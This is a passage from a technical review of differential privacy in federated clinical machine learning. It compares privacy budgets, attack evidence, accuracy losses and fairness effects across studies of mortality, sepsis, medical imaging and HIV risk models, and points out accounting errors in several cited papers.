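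These noise levels correspond to very weak guarantees. If a client had clipped one image's gradient to a length of 4 and then added noise of 0.1, the epsilon for a single step would be about 1,000, or about 80,000 with noise of 0.01. Badiya and colleagues clipped after adding the noise, so even these figures don't apply to their experiment. But the result fits with Ziller's. Noise of 0.1 on each of 3.5 million numbers has a total length nearly 50 times that of the clipped gradient, which is enough to defeat a search that relies on an exact match.

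None of these attackers used what they would know about the defence. The training plan usually includes the clipping bound and the noise multiplier, so a server could clip the gradient of each guessed image in the same way before comparing it with the client's update, and ignore differences smaller than the noise. It could also search for one image that fits the updates from many rounds. Badiya and colleagues list attackers who adapt to the defence as an open problem.

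### Which budget for which threat

The evidence supports quite different privacy budgets for different threats. Each epsilon below should cover everything a patient contributes over the whole training, not just one image or one round.

| What the hospital wants to prevent | Epsilon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone learns that a known person was in the data, and this reveals a diagnosis | About 1 or less | Proof |
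| Someone who knows most of a patient's record works out the rest | About 1 or less | Proof, since few candidates remain |
| Someone without a copy of a scan rebuilds it | Up to about 8 with many patients, less with a few hundred | Calculated limits, which depend on the training settings |
| A server runs today's published attacks on images | Even millions or billions may be enough | Experiments only |

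A hospital in the last row is still better off with weak noise than with none, as Ziller and colleagues argue, but it shouldn't tell patients that it has a privacy guarantee. There is no comparable evidence that such weak noise works for tabular data or text, and one reason to doubt it is that many entries have only a few possible values.

A fair test of the dispute would train one clinical model with DP-SGD at several privacy budgets, for example 1, 8, 1,000 and a million, using the batch sizes and number of rounds of a real federation. The attacker would know the clipping bound and noise multiplier, see every update, and have an image generator trained on public scans. The same attacker would also attempt reconstruction without the updates, to show how much they add, because a generator can produce a convincing X-ray without them. People, ideally radiologists, would judge whether a reconstructed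 scan shows the patient's own anatomy or disease.

The same runs should measure membership inference at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This takes at least 10,000 records from outside the training data, since a smaller set would produce too few false positives to measure the rate reliably. Training many models on random halves of the patients, as Knolle and colleagues did, would show the risk to each patient and not just the average. The test can also show that the epsilon a hospital has calculated is too low. If an attack finds 30% of the members at that false-positive rate, the true epsilon must be at least $\ln(0.30/0.001)$, or about 5.7.

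If the adapted attacker still couldn't rebuild scans at an epsilon of a million, hospitals that worry only about reconstruction could use very little noise with much more confidence. If the attacker succeeded at an epsilon of 1,000, the zeros in Ziller's table would be due more to the limits of the 2024 attacks than to the protection from the noise.

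## What the noise costs in accuracy in clinical studies

The measured loss from differential privacy ranges from almost nothing to nearly all of a model's usefulness, and two recent federated studies are close to these extremes. In a study of nearly half a million admissions, noise hardly changed the AUC of a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Strong noise left a sepsis prediction model not much better than guessing in a study of 648 patients. The stated epsilon is doubtful in both studies, which matters as much as the loss.

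### Predicting deaths from 466,351 admissions

In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, Tertulino (2025) treated five care units in MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records, as separate hospitals. About 2% of the admissions ended in death. The model was a neural network with about 17,000 parameters and 66 inputs, including age, insurance type and laboratory values from the first 24 hours. The units trained it for 50 rounds with FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises local models for moving far from the shared one. In the private version, each unit used DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 1.5 and a delta of 0.00001. The stated epsilons ranged from 1.19 for the largest unit to 9.12.

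| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| AUPRC | 0.255 | 0.215 |
| F1 | 0.295 | 0.230 |
| Precision | 0.221 | 0.139 |
| Recall | 0.443 | 0.674 |
| Training time | 8 minutes | 34 minutes |

Training took 4.1 times as long because the software had to compute and clip a separate gradient for every record.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 admissions and 198 of the patients die. Without noise, the model would flag about 88 of the patients who die, along with 309 who survive. With noise, it would flag 133 who die and about 830 who survive. The noisy model catches more of the deaths, but it raises about six false alarms for each death it catches, instead of three and a half. A ward with few staff to follow up alarms would notice the difference, although the AUC fell by only 0.001.

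The AUC barely shows this because it compares every patient who died with every patient who survived. Most of the about 9,800 survivors are easy to recognise, so placing a few hundred more survivors near the top of the ranking has little effect on the AUC. Precision falls a lot, because the model flags only a few hundred patients in total.

Tertulino suggests that noise distorted the model's probabilities more than its ranking of patients, but that can't be the whole explanation. The AUPRC, like the AUC, depends only on the ranking, so the ranking must have become worse among the patients with the highest predicted risk. Tertulino also chose a separate F1 threshold for each model using separate validation data, which should correct for probabilities that are all too high or too low.

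The comparison with noise comes from a single run. Over five runs without noise, the standard deviation was 0.002 for the AUC, 0.019 for the AUPRC and 0.015 for F1. The change in AUC could be due to chance. The drop in AUPRC is about twice the standard deviation and the drop in F1 is about four times, so these losses are probably real.

### Synthetic patients weaken the guarantee

Because deaths are rare, most of the units first used a method called SMOTE to add synthetic patients to their training data. SMOTE takes a patient who died, picks one of the most similar patients who also died, and creates a new record somewhere on the line between them. From a 70-year-old with a lactate of 4 and an 80-year-old with a lactate of 6, it might create a 73-year-old with a lactate of 4.6. The emergency department had about 6,000 deaths in its training data and added about 250,000 synthetic ones to make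 deaths as common as survivals.

Tertulino appears to have computed epsilon on this enlarged dataset. If so, DP-SGD protects a single row, but each real patient who died influenced many rows. In the emergency department, each of these patients was, on average, the starting point for 42 synthetic records and the neighbour for another 42. The last column below estimates the total for each unit, assuming that 70% of its admissions, the overall training share, were used for training.

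| Care unit | Admissions | Deaths | Stated epsilon | Training rows influenced by one patient who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Department | 374,252 | 8,574 | 1.19 | about 84 |
| Discharge Lounge | 49,386 | 168 | 3.64 | about 580 |
| Labor & Delivery | 20,337 | 1 | 9.12 | 1 (no oversampling) |
| Medicine/Cardiology | 11,209 | 149 | 8.75 | about 150 |
| Medicine | 11,167 | 334 | 8.85 | about 64 |

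As with a patient who has several admissions, epsilon has to be multiplied by the number of rows that draw on the patient's data. For someone who died in the emergency department, this raises epsilon from 1.19 to about 100. Delta grows even faster, so no useful guarantee remains. The practical leak may be much smaller, since each synthetic record blends two patients, but nobody tested this by attacking the model. For patients who survived, the stated epsilon is roughly right for a single admission, but patients in the wider dataset had 2.4 admissions on average.

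Oversampling also made the stated epsilons smaller. It roughly doubled the number of rows in the two medicine units, so each row had a smaller chance of being in any given batch. Labor & Delivery had too few deaths to oversample with SMOTE, so it had a larger epsilon than either medicine unit, although it had nearly twice as many real admissions.

A hospital can avoid the problem by giving deaths more weight in the loss instead of adding synthetic patients. Each real record then stays a single row, and clipping is applied after the weighting, so it still limits that record's influence. In Tertulino's tests on pooled data without noise, a weighted loss gave an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.886 for oversampling, so replacing SMOTE with weighting might also have improved the model.

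### Predicting sepsis from 648 patients

In *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2026) used records of abdominal surgery patients from three Chinese hospitals. The training set had 453 patients, 371 from one hospital and only 24 from the smallest. The test set had the other 195 patients, 57 of whom had sepsis.

| Stated epsilon | AUC | F1 | Sepsis cases flagged, of 57 | False alarms, of 138 |
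|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.890 | 0.646 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.792 | 0.595 | 44 | 47 |
| 5 | 0.682 | 0.556 | 40 | 47 |
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.483 | 36 | 56 |

At an epsilon of 1, 39% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 29% of all patients in the test set, so a doctor would learn very little from an alarm. The test set is too small to rank the two strongest noise levels, because an AUC of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.045 with this many patients. The drop in AUC from 0.890 to 0.792 is harder to explain by chance.

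These losses don't show what an epsilon of 10, 5 or 1 costs, because the method doesn't provide the guarantee it states. Each hospital adds Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise, to every number in its update. The scale of the noise is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert_1}{\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon},$$

where $\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the update and $N$ is the hospital's number of patients. For differential privacy, the noise has to cover the largest change that any one patient could cause. Tian and colleagues estimate this change from the update itself and never clip anything, so there is no fixed limit on it. A very unusual patient could change the update by more than the formula allows for.

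The amount of noise also reveals information. If including one patient's data doubles the length of the update, the noise doubles too. A server that receives thousands of noisy numbers can estimate their spread and so tell whether that patient was included. Tian and colleagues also apply epsilon to each round separately and report no total. Under simple addition, 50 rounds at an epsilon of 10 would come to 500.

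The noise is still heavy. Summed over a model's $d$ parameters, it is about $d/(\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon)$ times as large as the update. For a network with 5,000 parameters at the largest hospital, this would be 26 times at a stated epsilon of 10 and 260 times at 1. The study is therefore good evidence that a small federation can't tolerate much noise, but it doesn't reliably show how much privacy is gained in return for the lost accuracy.

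### Losses too small for the noise

In two other federated studies from 2026, the models lost less accuracy than such strong noise should cause, and both papers contain contradictions.

Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy*, predicted heart disease from 13 inputs. They used five public datasets with 5,158 patients in total, of whom 4,238 came from the Framingham study in Massachusetts. In their method, the server keeps a running average of past updates and uses it to adjust the model, so much of the random noise cancels. The averaging uses up no privacy budget.

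In the heart study, F1 was 79.5% without noise and 79.2%, 78.9% and 78.1% at stated epsilons of 4.2, 2.2 and 1.2. But the noise is meant to hide a whole hospital's participation, and the hospitals took part in all 100 rounds. With the study's noise multipliers of 0.8 to 1.5, standard accounting with a delta of 0.00001 gives epsilons of about 130, 80 and 50. Tertulino warns in a separate mortality study that this kind of protection gives unusably large epsilons with five participants, from 100,000 to a million. Epsilons that large would require far weaker noise than the heart study used.

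The small loss is also hard to explain. The network has about 3,000 parameters, so noise with a multiplier of 1.5 is about 80 times as long as the longest update that clipping allows. The server's running average would reduce the noise by a factor of about four, which still leaves far more noise than signal in any round. In an earlier study by the same group, on 30,000 synthetic patients, record-level noise at an epsilon of 13.4 lowered F1 by about six points. Hiding a whole hospital should reduce accuracy more than hiding one record, yet the loss reported here is smaller.

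Some of the paper's other results can't be right. At the Swiss hospital, 94% of patients had heart disease and the model reportedly found 77.4% of them. It therefore missed about 21% of all patients, so its accuracy can't have been above 79%, but the paper reports 90.2%. The Long Beach figures have the same problem. Until someone repeats the experiment, the paper is weak evidence that strong privacy lowers F1 by only one point.

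In *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification*, Makhanov, Abdikenov and colleagues (2026) trained seven image networks on 15,847 ultrasound images divided among eight simulated hospitals. For each task, the table shows the accuracy of the best network with a noise multiplier of 2 and of the same network without noise.

| Task | Network | Without noise | With noise |
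|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | VGG19 | 96.4% | 85.8% |
| Benign or malignant | VGG16 | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| Normal, benign or malignant | VGG19 | 84.3% | 54.8% |

The abstract gives an epsilon below 1 for this noise, while a table in the same paper gives about 270 by one method and 30,250 by another. Neither of the larger figures matches the algorithm as the paper describes it. Makhanov and colleagues add the noise after averaging over 32 images, the same mistake as in the formula in Mohammadi's medical review. This makes the noise 32 times as strong as the multiplier indicates. Standard accounting then gives an epsilon of around 1 or less, so the abstract's figure may be correct by accident.

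Despite this noise, DenseNet-121 reached 83.6% accuracy in telling normal from abnormal images, and its accuracy hardly changed when the noise multiplier rose from 0.5 to 3. Noise this strong should prevent a large network from learning anything. DenseNet-121 has 8 million parameters, so the noise vector would be more than 5,000 times as long as the longest clipped gradient.

The likely explanation is that the model labelled almost every image abnormal. One run had an accuracy of 84.5%, an average precision of 0.869 and an F1 of 0.778. These figures fit a test set in which about 84% of the images are abnormal and the model labels only two or so as normal. Such a test set would also differ from the dataset as described, which is two-thirds abnormal. If so, the reported screening accuracy of above 82% under strong privacy reflects the proportion of abnormal images in the test set rather than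 the model's ability to identify them. The paper's data statement also refers to a collection of microscope images of tissue instead of ultrasound scans.

### The range across kinds of data

Mohammadi and colleagues' review of 74 studies, which covers work up to March 2025, has the widest collection of results. The table gives a selection, with the epsilon for each result in brackets. Models and datasets differ between rows, so only results in the same row can be safely compared.

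| Data | Measure | Without noise | Epsilon of 3 or less | Epsilon of 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Federated** | | | | |
| Tissue images, lung cancer | Accuracy | 82% | 81% (2.9) | 78% (10) |
| MRI | Accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (1) | 90% (10) |
| MRI, brain tumours and Alzheimer's disease | Accuracy | 88% | | 78% (5.6) |
| Intensive-care time series | Accuracy | 88.5% | 75.3% (2) | 78.2% (10) |
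| Chest X-ray | Accuracy | 99% | 90% (0.3) | |
| **Centralised** | | | | |
| Chest X-ray | AUC | 0.897 | 0.840 (0.5) | 0.874 (7.9) |
| Abdominal CT | AUC | 0.997 | 0.920 (0.5) | 0.993 (8) |
| Speech disorders | Accuracy | 99.1% | 88.3% (0.9) | 95.3% (7.5) |
| Skin images | Accuracy | 69.1% | 43% (3) | 61.2% (10) |
| Tables of patient data | AUC | 0.98 | 0.70 (1) | 0.92 (10) |
| Gene variants | Accuracy | 96% | 87% (1) | |

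The review concludes that performance usually stays close to the original at an epsilon of 5 to 10 and often falls sharply near 1. That is a fair summary of the centralised imaging studies, but the federated results show losses of four to ten points in three of the four rows with a figure for the higher range. The review calls the loss on MRI modest, but the model in the study it cites lost ten points at an epsilon of 5.6.

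The lung-cancer result comes from one of the earlier attempts to combine federated learning with differential privacy on medical images (Adnan et al., 2022). According to the review, the model was more accurate with more noise, reaching 81% at an epsilon of 2.9 and 78% at an epsilon of 10. More noise shouldn't help, so the three-point difference is probably due to chance or an error in the table. The difference also gives a rough idea of how far off any single figure in such a table can be.

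The loss of accuracy also depends on the network. In federated chest X-ray experiments from 2022 with 36 simulated clients, DenseNet121 lost little AUC under noise, while ResNet50 did worse at every privacy budget. Attackers could rebuild images from both networks' unprotected updates, particularly late in training.

### Why the losses differ so much

Most of the spread fits the rule that the length of the noise relative to the signal grows with $\sqrt{d}/(n\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of records. The emergency department in the mortality study trained a network of 17,000 parameters on about 262,000 real admissions. If the largest hospital in the sepsis study had trained the same network with proper DP-SGD on its 371 patients, the ratio would have been about 80 times as large as in the mortality study at an epsilon of 10, and more than 800 times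 as large at an epsilon of 1. Ziller's results on liver scans and on the large radiology collection show the same effect of sample size.

Image networks are at a disadvantage because they have millions of parameters. Many of the better results in Mohammadi's table come from models pretrained on other data. In one chest X-ray study in the review, networks trained from scratch with DP-SGD failed to learn useful features, but pretrained networks kept most of their accuracy. Pretraining on ordinary speech even helped models for speech disorders. Pretraining isn't always enough, though. Makhanov and colleagues also started from pretrained weights, but then trained all the layers, so the noise affected every parameter.

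Some tasks also have an obvious signal that survives a lot of noise. One of the CT studies in the review kept an accuracy of 97.4% at an epsilon of 8, but its model only had to detect whether a scan used a contrast agent. The inputs in the mortality study include the number of diagnoses and procedures recorded during the whole stay. Sicker patients accumulate more of both, so these counts make death easier to predict, but a real early-warning system wouldn't have them on the first day. A model without them might lose more AUC to the same noise. Skin images are at the other extreme, with a model that was right only 69% of the time without noise and lost 26 points at an epsilon of 3.

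The measured loss of accuracy also depends on where researchers test the model. In a chest X-ray study across several institutions, AUCs at hospitals whose data was not used in training ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 without noise and from 0.67 to 0.89 with noise at an epsilon between about 1 and 10. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that noise may stop a model from relying on quirks of its training data. If so, tests on patients from the training hospitals overstate how much noise reduces accuracy at other hospitals.

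### Checking a reported trade-off

Few of these studies used data from separate hospitals. MIMIC-IV comes from a single source, and the ultrasound study split one image collection at random among clients, then altered the brightness and contrast for each. Differences between real hospitals probably increase the accuracy lost to clipping, because patients who are unusual for the federation tend to have large gradients.

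Another weakness is the reliance on single training runs. In *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI*, Vasanthi, Darshne and colleagues (2026) trained one model for each type of protection, with five simulated hospitals. Accuracy was 95.9% without protection, 94.0% with secure aggregation and 92.9% with noise. Secure aggregation changes the model only by rounding, so the 1.9-point gap must be due to chance or a fault in the experiment. The three-point drop with noise is not much larger. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.995 to 0.992.

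The same study's numerical analysis of privacy leakage gives scores of 1.0 for no protection, 0.6 for secure aggregation, 0.4 for noise and 0.2 for both together. Its pseudocode shows that the researchers assigned these scores by hand rather than deriving them from an attack. For the chart of possible trade-offs, the pseudocode calculates accuracy by subtracting a penalty from a starting value, and leakage as one divided by the privacy budget. The chart therefore shows the researchers' assumptions, not a measured trade-off.

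Tian and colleagues do something similar with their sepsis model. They describe an attacker who takes over the server and tries to reconstruct patient data, and they report a reconstruction error that rises from 0.23 without noise to 0.63 at an epsilon of 1. But their formula for this error only compares the model's predicted probability of sepsis with the true diagnosis, so the error rises whenever noise makes the predictions worse. A model that predicted 0.5 for every patient would have an error of 0.50. The study therefore has no evidence for its claim that attackers can't recover patient data from the updates.

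Mohammadi and colleagues found that many papers leave delta out or choose it without giving a reason, and that federated studies also often omit the clipping bound or the accounting method. Tertulino's mortality study reports a delta of 0.00001, which is too large for the emergency department because delta should be smaller than one divided by the number of records, or about 0.000004. Correcting this would raise epsilon only slightly.

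The choice of measure can also make the same loss look small or large. In the mortality study, noise reduced the AUC by 0.1%, the AUPRC by 16% and F1 by 22%. Makhanov and colleagues recorded neither the AUC nor the predicted probabilities, which makes it hard to tell a weak model from one that always gives the same answer. For a rare outcome, a study should report at least the AUC, the AUPRC, and the number of false alarms at a fixed recall. None of the federated studies here reported the number of false alarms at a fixed recall, although a ward could use that figure most directly.

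### Comparing the loss with the gain from joining

A hospital deciding whether to join a federation needs to compare the shared model with noise added to the model it could train alone without noise. Most of these studies compare the shared model only with one trained on pooled data, but hospitals usually can't pool their data.

| Study and measure | Pooled data | Federated, no noise | Federated with noise |
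|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, AUC | 0.929 | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| Mortality, AUPRC | 0.312 | 0.255 | 0.215 |
| Sepsis, AUC | 0.903 | 0.890 | 0.792 at a stated epsilon of 10 |
| Brain tumours, accuracy | 98.9% | 95.9% | 92.9% |

(The pooled figures for mortality are averages over five runs, and the federated ones come from one run.)

In the mortality study, federated training lowered AUC much more than the noise did. FedAvg, the usual method of combining updates, averaged an AUC of 0.857 over five runs, compared with 0.897 for FedProx. Hospitals with that much data might therefore gain more from a better way of combining their updates than from a larger epsilon. In the sepsis study, the noise lowered AUC more than federated training did, by about 0.10 even at its weakest, compared with about 0.01.

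Only the heart study compares the shared model with models that each hospital trained alone. The shared model's F1 was 3.2 points higher at the Cleveland clinic and 2.8 points higher at the Hungarian one, each with about 300 patients. At Framingham, which had 4,238 patients, the two models were within half a point of each other. If these figures are right, noise that lowers F1 by one or two points would still leave the small hospitals slightly better off joining, but Framingham would be worse off. However, each small hospital had only about 60 test patients, so three points of F1 correspond to about two patients. The study's other inconsistencies also make this comparison uncertain.

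The gain can be much larger for a hospital that can't train a useful model alone. All 24 training patients from the smallest hospital in the sepsis study had sepsis, so a model trained there had no examples of patients without sepsis to learn from. Labor & Delivery had one death in more than 20,000 admissions. Such sites could accept a lot of noise and still benefit, if the shared model works on their own patients. A hospital with thousands of well-labelled records has less to gain. In the review by Diniz and colleagues, decentralized training failed to beat a single site's own model in 17% of comparisons, and a further loss of accuracy from noise would raise that share.

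## Which patients and hospitals bear the loss

A two-point drop in AUC can mean that a model became slightly worse for everyone, or that it stopped working for a small group and stayed the same for the rest. DP-SGD can cause the second kind of loss because clipping and noise affect some patients more than others. The same noise also gives patients at small hospitals a weaker privacy guarantee than patients at large ones.

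### How clipping and noise affect unusual patients

Suppose a batch for the tuberculosis model contains 100 X-rays, five of them from miners with silicosis, a disease whose scars can look like tuberculosis. The model is often wrong about the miners, so their gradients are larger than those of the other 95 patients, whom it already classifies well. For simplicity, assume that each of the 95 has a gradient of 0.5 for one parameter, each miner has a gradient of 5 for a second parameter, and all other gradient entries are zero. The clipping bound is 1 and the noise multiplier is 4.

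| | Parameter for most patients | Parameter for the miners |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gradients | 47.5 | 25 |
| Sum after clipping | 47.5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that the noise reverses the step | almost 0 | 11% |

Clipping removes four fifths of the miners' influence and does not affect the other patients' influence. The noise moves the miners' parameter the wrong way in about one step in ten. If the batch contained only one miner, this would happen in four steps out of ten. A clipping bound of 5 would leave the miners' gradients unclipped, but the noise would be five times as large. The miners' parameter would still move the wrong way in 11% of steps, and the other patients' parameter would become less reliable.

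In 2022 Esipova and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of different groups. According to *SoftAdaClip* (2025), a paper on a gentler form of clipping, they found that clipping shrinks the minority's gradients more than the majority's, which pulls the average gradient towards the majority's direction.

Even a large group can lose more accuracy than others. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, cite a 2021 experiment in which overrepresented groups lost more accuracy if their gradients were larger. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) mathematically derives three causes of unequal loss: clipping, a small share of the data, and features that are weak compared with the noise. Patients with a faint early nodule could therefore lose more accuracy than an equally large group with an obvious one.

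Clipping protects unusual patients by limiting their influence on the model, which also means the model learns less from them. These can be the patients whom Knolle and colleagues' membership attack identified almost every time, so the model may lose the most accuracy for the patients who most need protection.

### Why small hospitals get less for the same noise

With the same batch size, a small hospital is more likely to draw any given record at each training step, so the same noise multiplier gives it a larger epsilon. With batches of 64, that chance is 2.1% at a hospital with 3,000 records and 0.02% at one with 300,000. For the same number of passes over the data, the smaller hospital's epsilon is about ten times as large.

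*HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect for a federation in which each participant makes 90 passes over its data, with a noise multiplier of 0.8 and batches of about 32.

| Records at the participant | Epsilon |
|---|---|
| 59 | 92.9 |
| 250 | 45.5 |
| 1,000 | 20.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 |

A small hospital can use smaller batches. With 59 records, epsilon halves when the batch size drops from about 30 to about seven, but the noise in each averaged gradient becomes four times as large.

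A federation therefore has to decide who bears the loss. If every hospital uses the same noise, the smallest hospital's patients get the weakest privacy guarantee. If every hospital uses as much noise as the smallest one needs, the shared model becomes less accurate for everyone. If each hospital sets its own noise, the smallest one sends the noisiest updates, and the model learns least from its patients. Rahman and colleagues also regrouped the same people into two large participants, which lowered the highest epsilon from 93 to about 25. Hospitals could do this only by pooling records, which they joined the federation to avoid.

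### Age, sex and diagnosis in X-rays and CT scans

In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) tested whether noise widens the gaps between groups of patients. They trained one network to recognise eight findings on 193,311 chest X-rays from a hospital in Aachen, and another to detect pancreatic cancer on 1,625 abdominal CT scans from Munich. Both networks trained on pooled data, without federation. The X-ray network started from weights trained on another chest X-ray collection, and the CT network started from scratch. The table gives the AUC at each privacy budget.

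| Epsilon | X-ray, all | X-ray, under 30 | X-ray, 80 and over | CT, all | CT, men | CT, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.831 | 0.865 | 0.813 | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| 0.54 | 0.840 | 0.864 | 0.822 | 0.926 | 0.936 | 0.910 |
| 1.06 | 0.850 | 0.877 | 0.830 | 0.956 | 0.967 | 0.935 |
| 2.04 | 0.858 | 0.888 | 0.839 | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.954 |
| 4.71 | 0.869 | 0.891 | 0.851 | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.964 |
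| About 8 | 0.874 | 0.897 | 0.855 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.981 |
| No noise | 0.897 | 0.916 | 0.882 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

They concluded that noise largely did not amplify discrimination by age or sex, which they measured as the difference between groups in the share of correct predictions. On the X-rays, patients aged 80 and over were 2.7 points behind without noise and 1.6 at the strictest privacy budget.

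The AUCs are less reassuring. The AUC gap between the youngest and oldest X-ray patients grew from 3.5 points without noise to 5.2 at an epsilon of 0.29. On the CT scans, the gap between men and women grew from 1.0 to 3.2 points at an epsilon of 1.06, though that result comes from three training runs and 325 test scans. At the strictest budget, the share of correct predictions was 9.5 points lower for the second-oldest quarter of CT patients than for the others. Without noise, it was 0.3 points lower. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues acknowledge that strict budgets hurt some age groups in the CT data. Their reassuring conclusion is much better supported at an epsilon of about 8 than at 1 or less.

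Difficult diagnoses lost more AUC than easy ones. At an epsilon of 7.89, AUC fell by 3.8 points for congestion and by 1.6 for fluid around the right lung, although the test set had 3,275 images of each. Across the eight findings, the loss had almost no correlation with the number of cases (0.06) and a moderate one with how hard the finding was to diagnose without noise (0.44). With only eight findings, the second correlation could easily be chance, but the age results fit the same pattern. Patients under 30 supplied less than 3% of the training images but lost the least AUC, probably because their X-rays are clearer and show fewer other diseases.

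The stated epsilons somewhat overstate the privacy protection. For the X-rays, they apply to a single image, but patients had 4.3 images on average. For the CT scans, the sampling rate of 0.31 is 512 divided by all 1,625 scans, but the training set had only 975. If the batches contained 512 scans, the true epsilons are higher.

Later work suggests that the X-ray losses were mild partly because of the starting weights. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, used 591,884 X-rays from five collections. At an epsilon of 1 or less, the average AUC fell by 5.1% with weights from chest X-rays and by 17.8% with weights from labelled everyday photographs. On the smallest collection, with 12,000 training images, the AUC of the network that started from the photograph weights fell from 0.885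 to 0.594. The chest X-ray weights also gave the best results for whichever demographic group fared worst.

But those weights were trained on real patients' X-rays without any noise to protect them. Using DP-SGD for that first stage too lowered the average AUC at the strictest budget from 0.821 to 0.772. Starting from unprotected weights therefore avoids a loss of accuracy for one hospital's patients but leaves another hospital's patients exposed.

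Mohammadi and colleagues read the wider literature less favourably, concluding that noise can widen gaps between demographic groups. They cite a study of speech disorders in which some age groups lost disproportionately more accuracy. Only five of the 74 studies they reviewed examined fairness, and all five trained models on pooled data. Tayebi Arasteh led three of the five and is the review's corresponding author, so few independent groups have studied the question.

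### Thirteen cities and a test for HIV risk

Rahman and colleagues measured privacy, accuracy and fairness together in one federation. They used a 2013–2014 survey of 4,716 men who have sex with men, 10.5% of whom had HIV. Each of the 13 European cities in the survey was a participant, with 59 to 127 men in its training data. A small network estimated each man's HIV risk from 51 inputs about his background and behaviour, to help decide whom to test first.

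| Training | Epsilon in the smallest city | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Each city alone | | 0.565 |
| Together, no noise | | 0.628 |
| Together, with noise | 93 | 0.650 |
| Together, with noise | 22 | 0.629 |
| Together, with noise | 8 | 0.553 |
| Together, with noise | 4 | 0.524 |
| Together, with noise | 1 | 0.523 |

The slight gain at an epsilon of 93 came from clipping, since clipping without noise gave 0.651. At an epsilon of 8, the shared model was no better than the models that cities trained alone. Even the best method on pooled data reached only 0.696. The participants were very small and the prediction task was hard. A federation of large hospitals would do better.

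With noise at an epsilon of 93, recall (the share of HIV-positive men whom the model flagged) ranged from 0.30 in Vilnius to 0.78 in Brussels. Among the nine cities with at least ten HIV-positive men in the test data, Bucharest had the lowest recall, 0.31. Bucharest also had the fewest training records, the weakest privacy guarantee and the highest share of men with HIV.

Noise probably didn't cause these differences. The gap between the best and worst city was 0.48 with noise and 0.47 without, and the uncertainty interval for a single city was typically about 0.28 wide. Noise also had no measurable effect on the overall AUC at an epsilon of 93, so this comparison can't show how a strong privacy guarantee would affect each city.

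### Missed cases and false alarms

Suppose noise lowers every estimated risk for patients over 80 by 30%. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUC within that age group doesn't change. But with a threshold of 0.30, the model now misses every sick patient over 80 whose estimate was between 0.30 and 0.43 before the noise. If the noise raised the estimates instead, this group would get more false alarms.

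Such shifts can be large. In the HIV study, Rahman and colleagues trained the model five times at an epsilon of 8, changing only the random numbers. The AUC varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.023, but recall ranged from 0.12 to 0.73. Of the 249 men with HIV in the test data, the model identified about 30 in one run and about 180 in another. The threshold was unreliable because the researchers set it using the noisy model's predictions for the training data.

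For the men concerned, a missed case can delay diagnosis and treatment and lead to further infections. A false alarm causes an unnecessary test, anxiety and possibly stigma. In the federation trained without noise, letting each city set its own threshold to correct its errors widened the gap in recall from 0.47 to 0.50 and the gap in false-positive rates from 0.22 to 0.33, because each city had only 4 to 34 positive cases from which to choose a threshold.

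### Is private training unfair?

In 2019 Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that DP-SGD lowered accuracy more for some groups than for others, for example in face classification. Farrand and colleagues found the same in 2020, even when the groups differed only slightly in size and the privacy guarantees were weak. In 2023 de Oliveira and colleagues objected that such studies had reused learning rates and other settings chosen for training without noise. They found that unequal losses were not inevitable when the settings were chosen for noisy training. However, they measured AUC, while most earlier studies had measured accuracy.

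Demelius and colleagues tested this objection on six datasets, none of them clinical, mostly at an epsilon of 5. Better settings improved the balance between accuracy and fairness but didn't reliably remove the unequal losses. On an income-prediction dataset, DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap between men and women but not the AUC gap, so some of the disagreement may come from researchers using different measures.

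The HIV study supports de Oliveira's point about settings. With the first learning rate Rahman and colleagues tried, the AUC was about 0.53 at four noise levels and with clipping alone. A better learning rate raised it to 0.65 at the same epsilon of 93. In the first version of their paper, they had blamed the small participants for the failure, which mostly came from the learning rate. However, choosing settings on patient data uses up privacy budget, and their stated epsilons don't include this.

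A small gap in performance between groups isn't always a good sign. Farrand and colleagues found that very strong noise can make a model fairer by making its predictions more random. At an epsilon of 4, the HIV model was close to guessing, so equal recall in every city would not have made it useful.

Some researchers have changed the clipping itself, as in DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which scales all gradients down together instead of shortening only the long ones. In the example with the miners, every gradient would be divided by five, giving sums of 9.5 and 5. The miners keep their share of influence, but the other patients' signal falls from 12 times the noise to 2.4 times, so they now bear part of the loss. Demelius and colleagues found that the method's benefits depended on the settings. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025)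 proposes a minimum for clipping bounds that adjust during training, so they can't fall low enough to erase minority groups' gradients.

### What federated studies leave out

Most studies of noise in federated learning report one average for the whole federation. To show which patients and hospitals bear the loss, they would need to report each hospital's epsilon and its missed cases and false alarms at the threshold it would use. They would also need several training runs at each of several privacy budgets, because a single run of the HIV model at an epsilon of 8 could have made it look either useful or useless.

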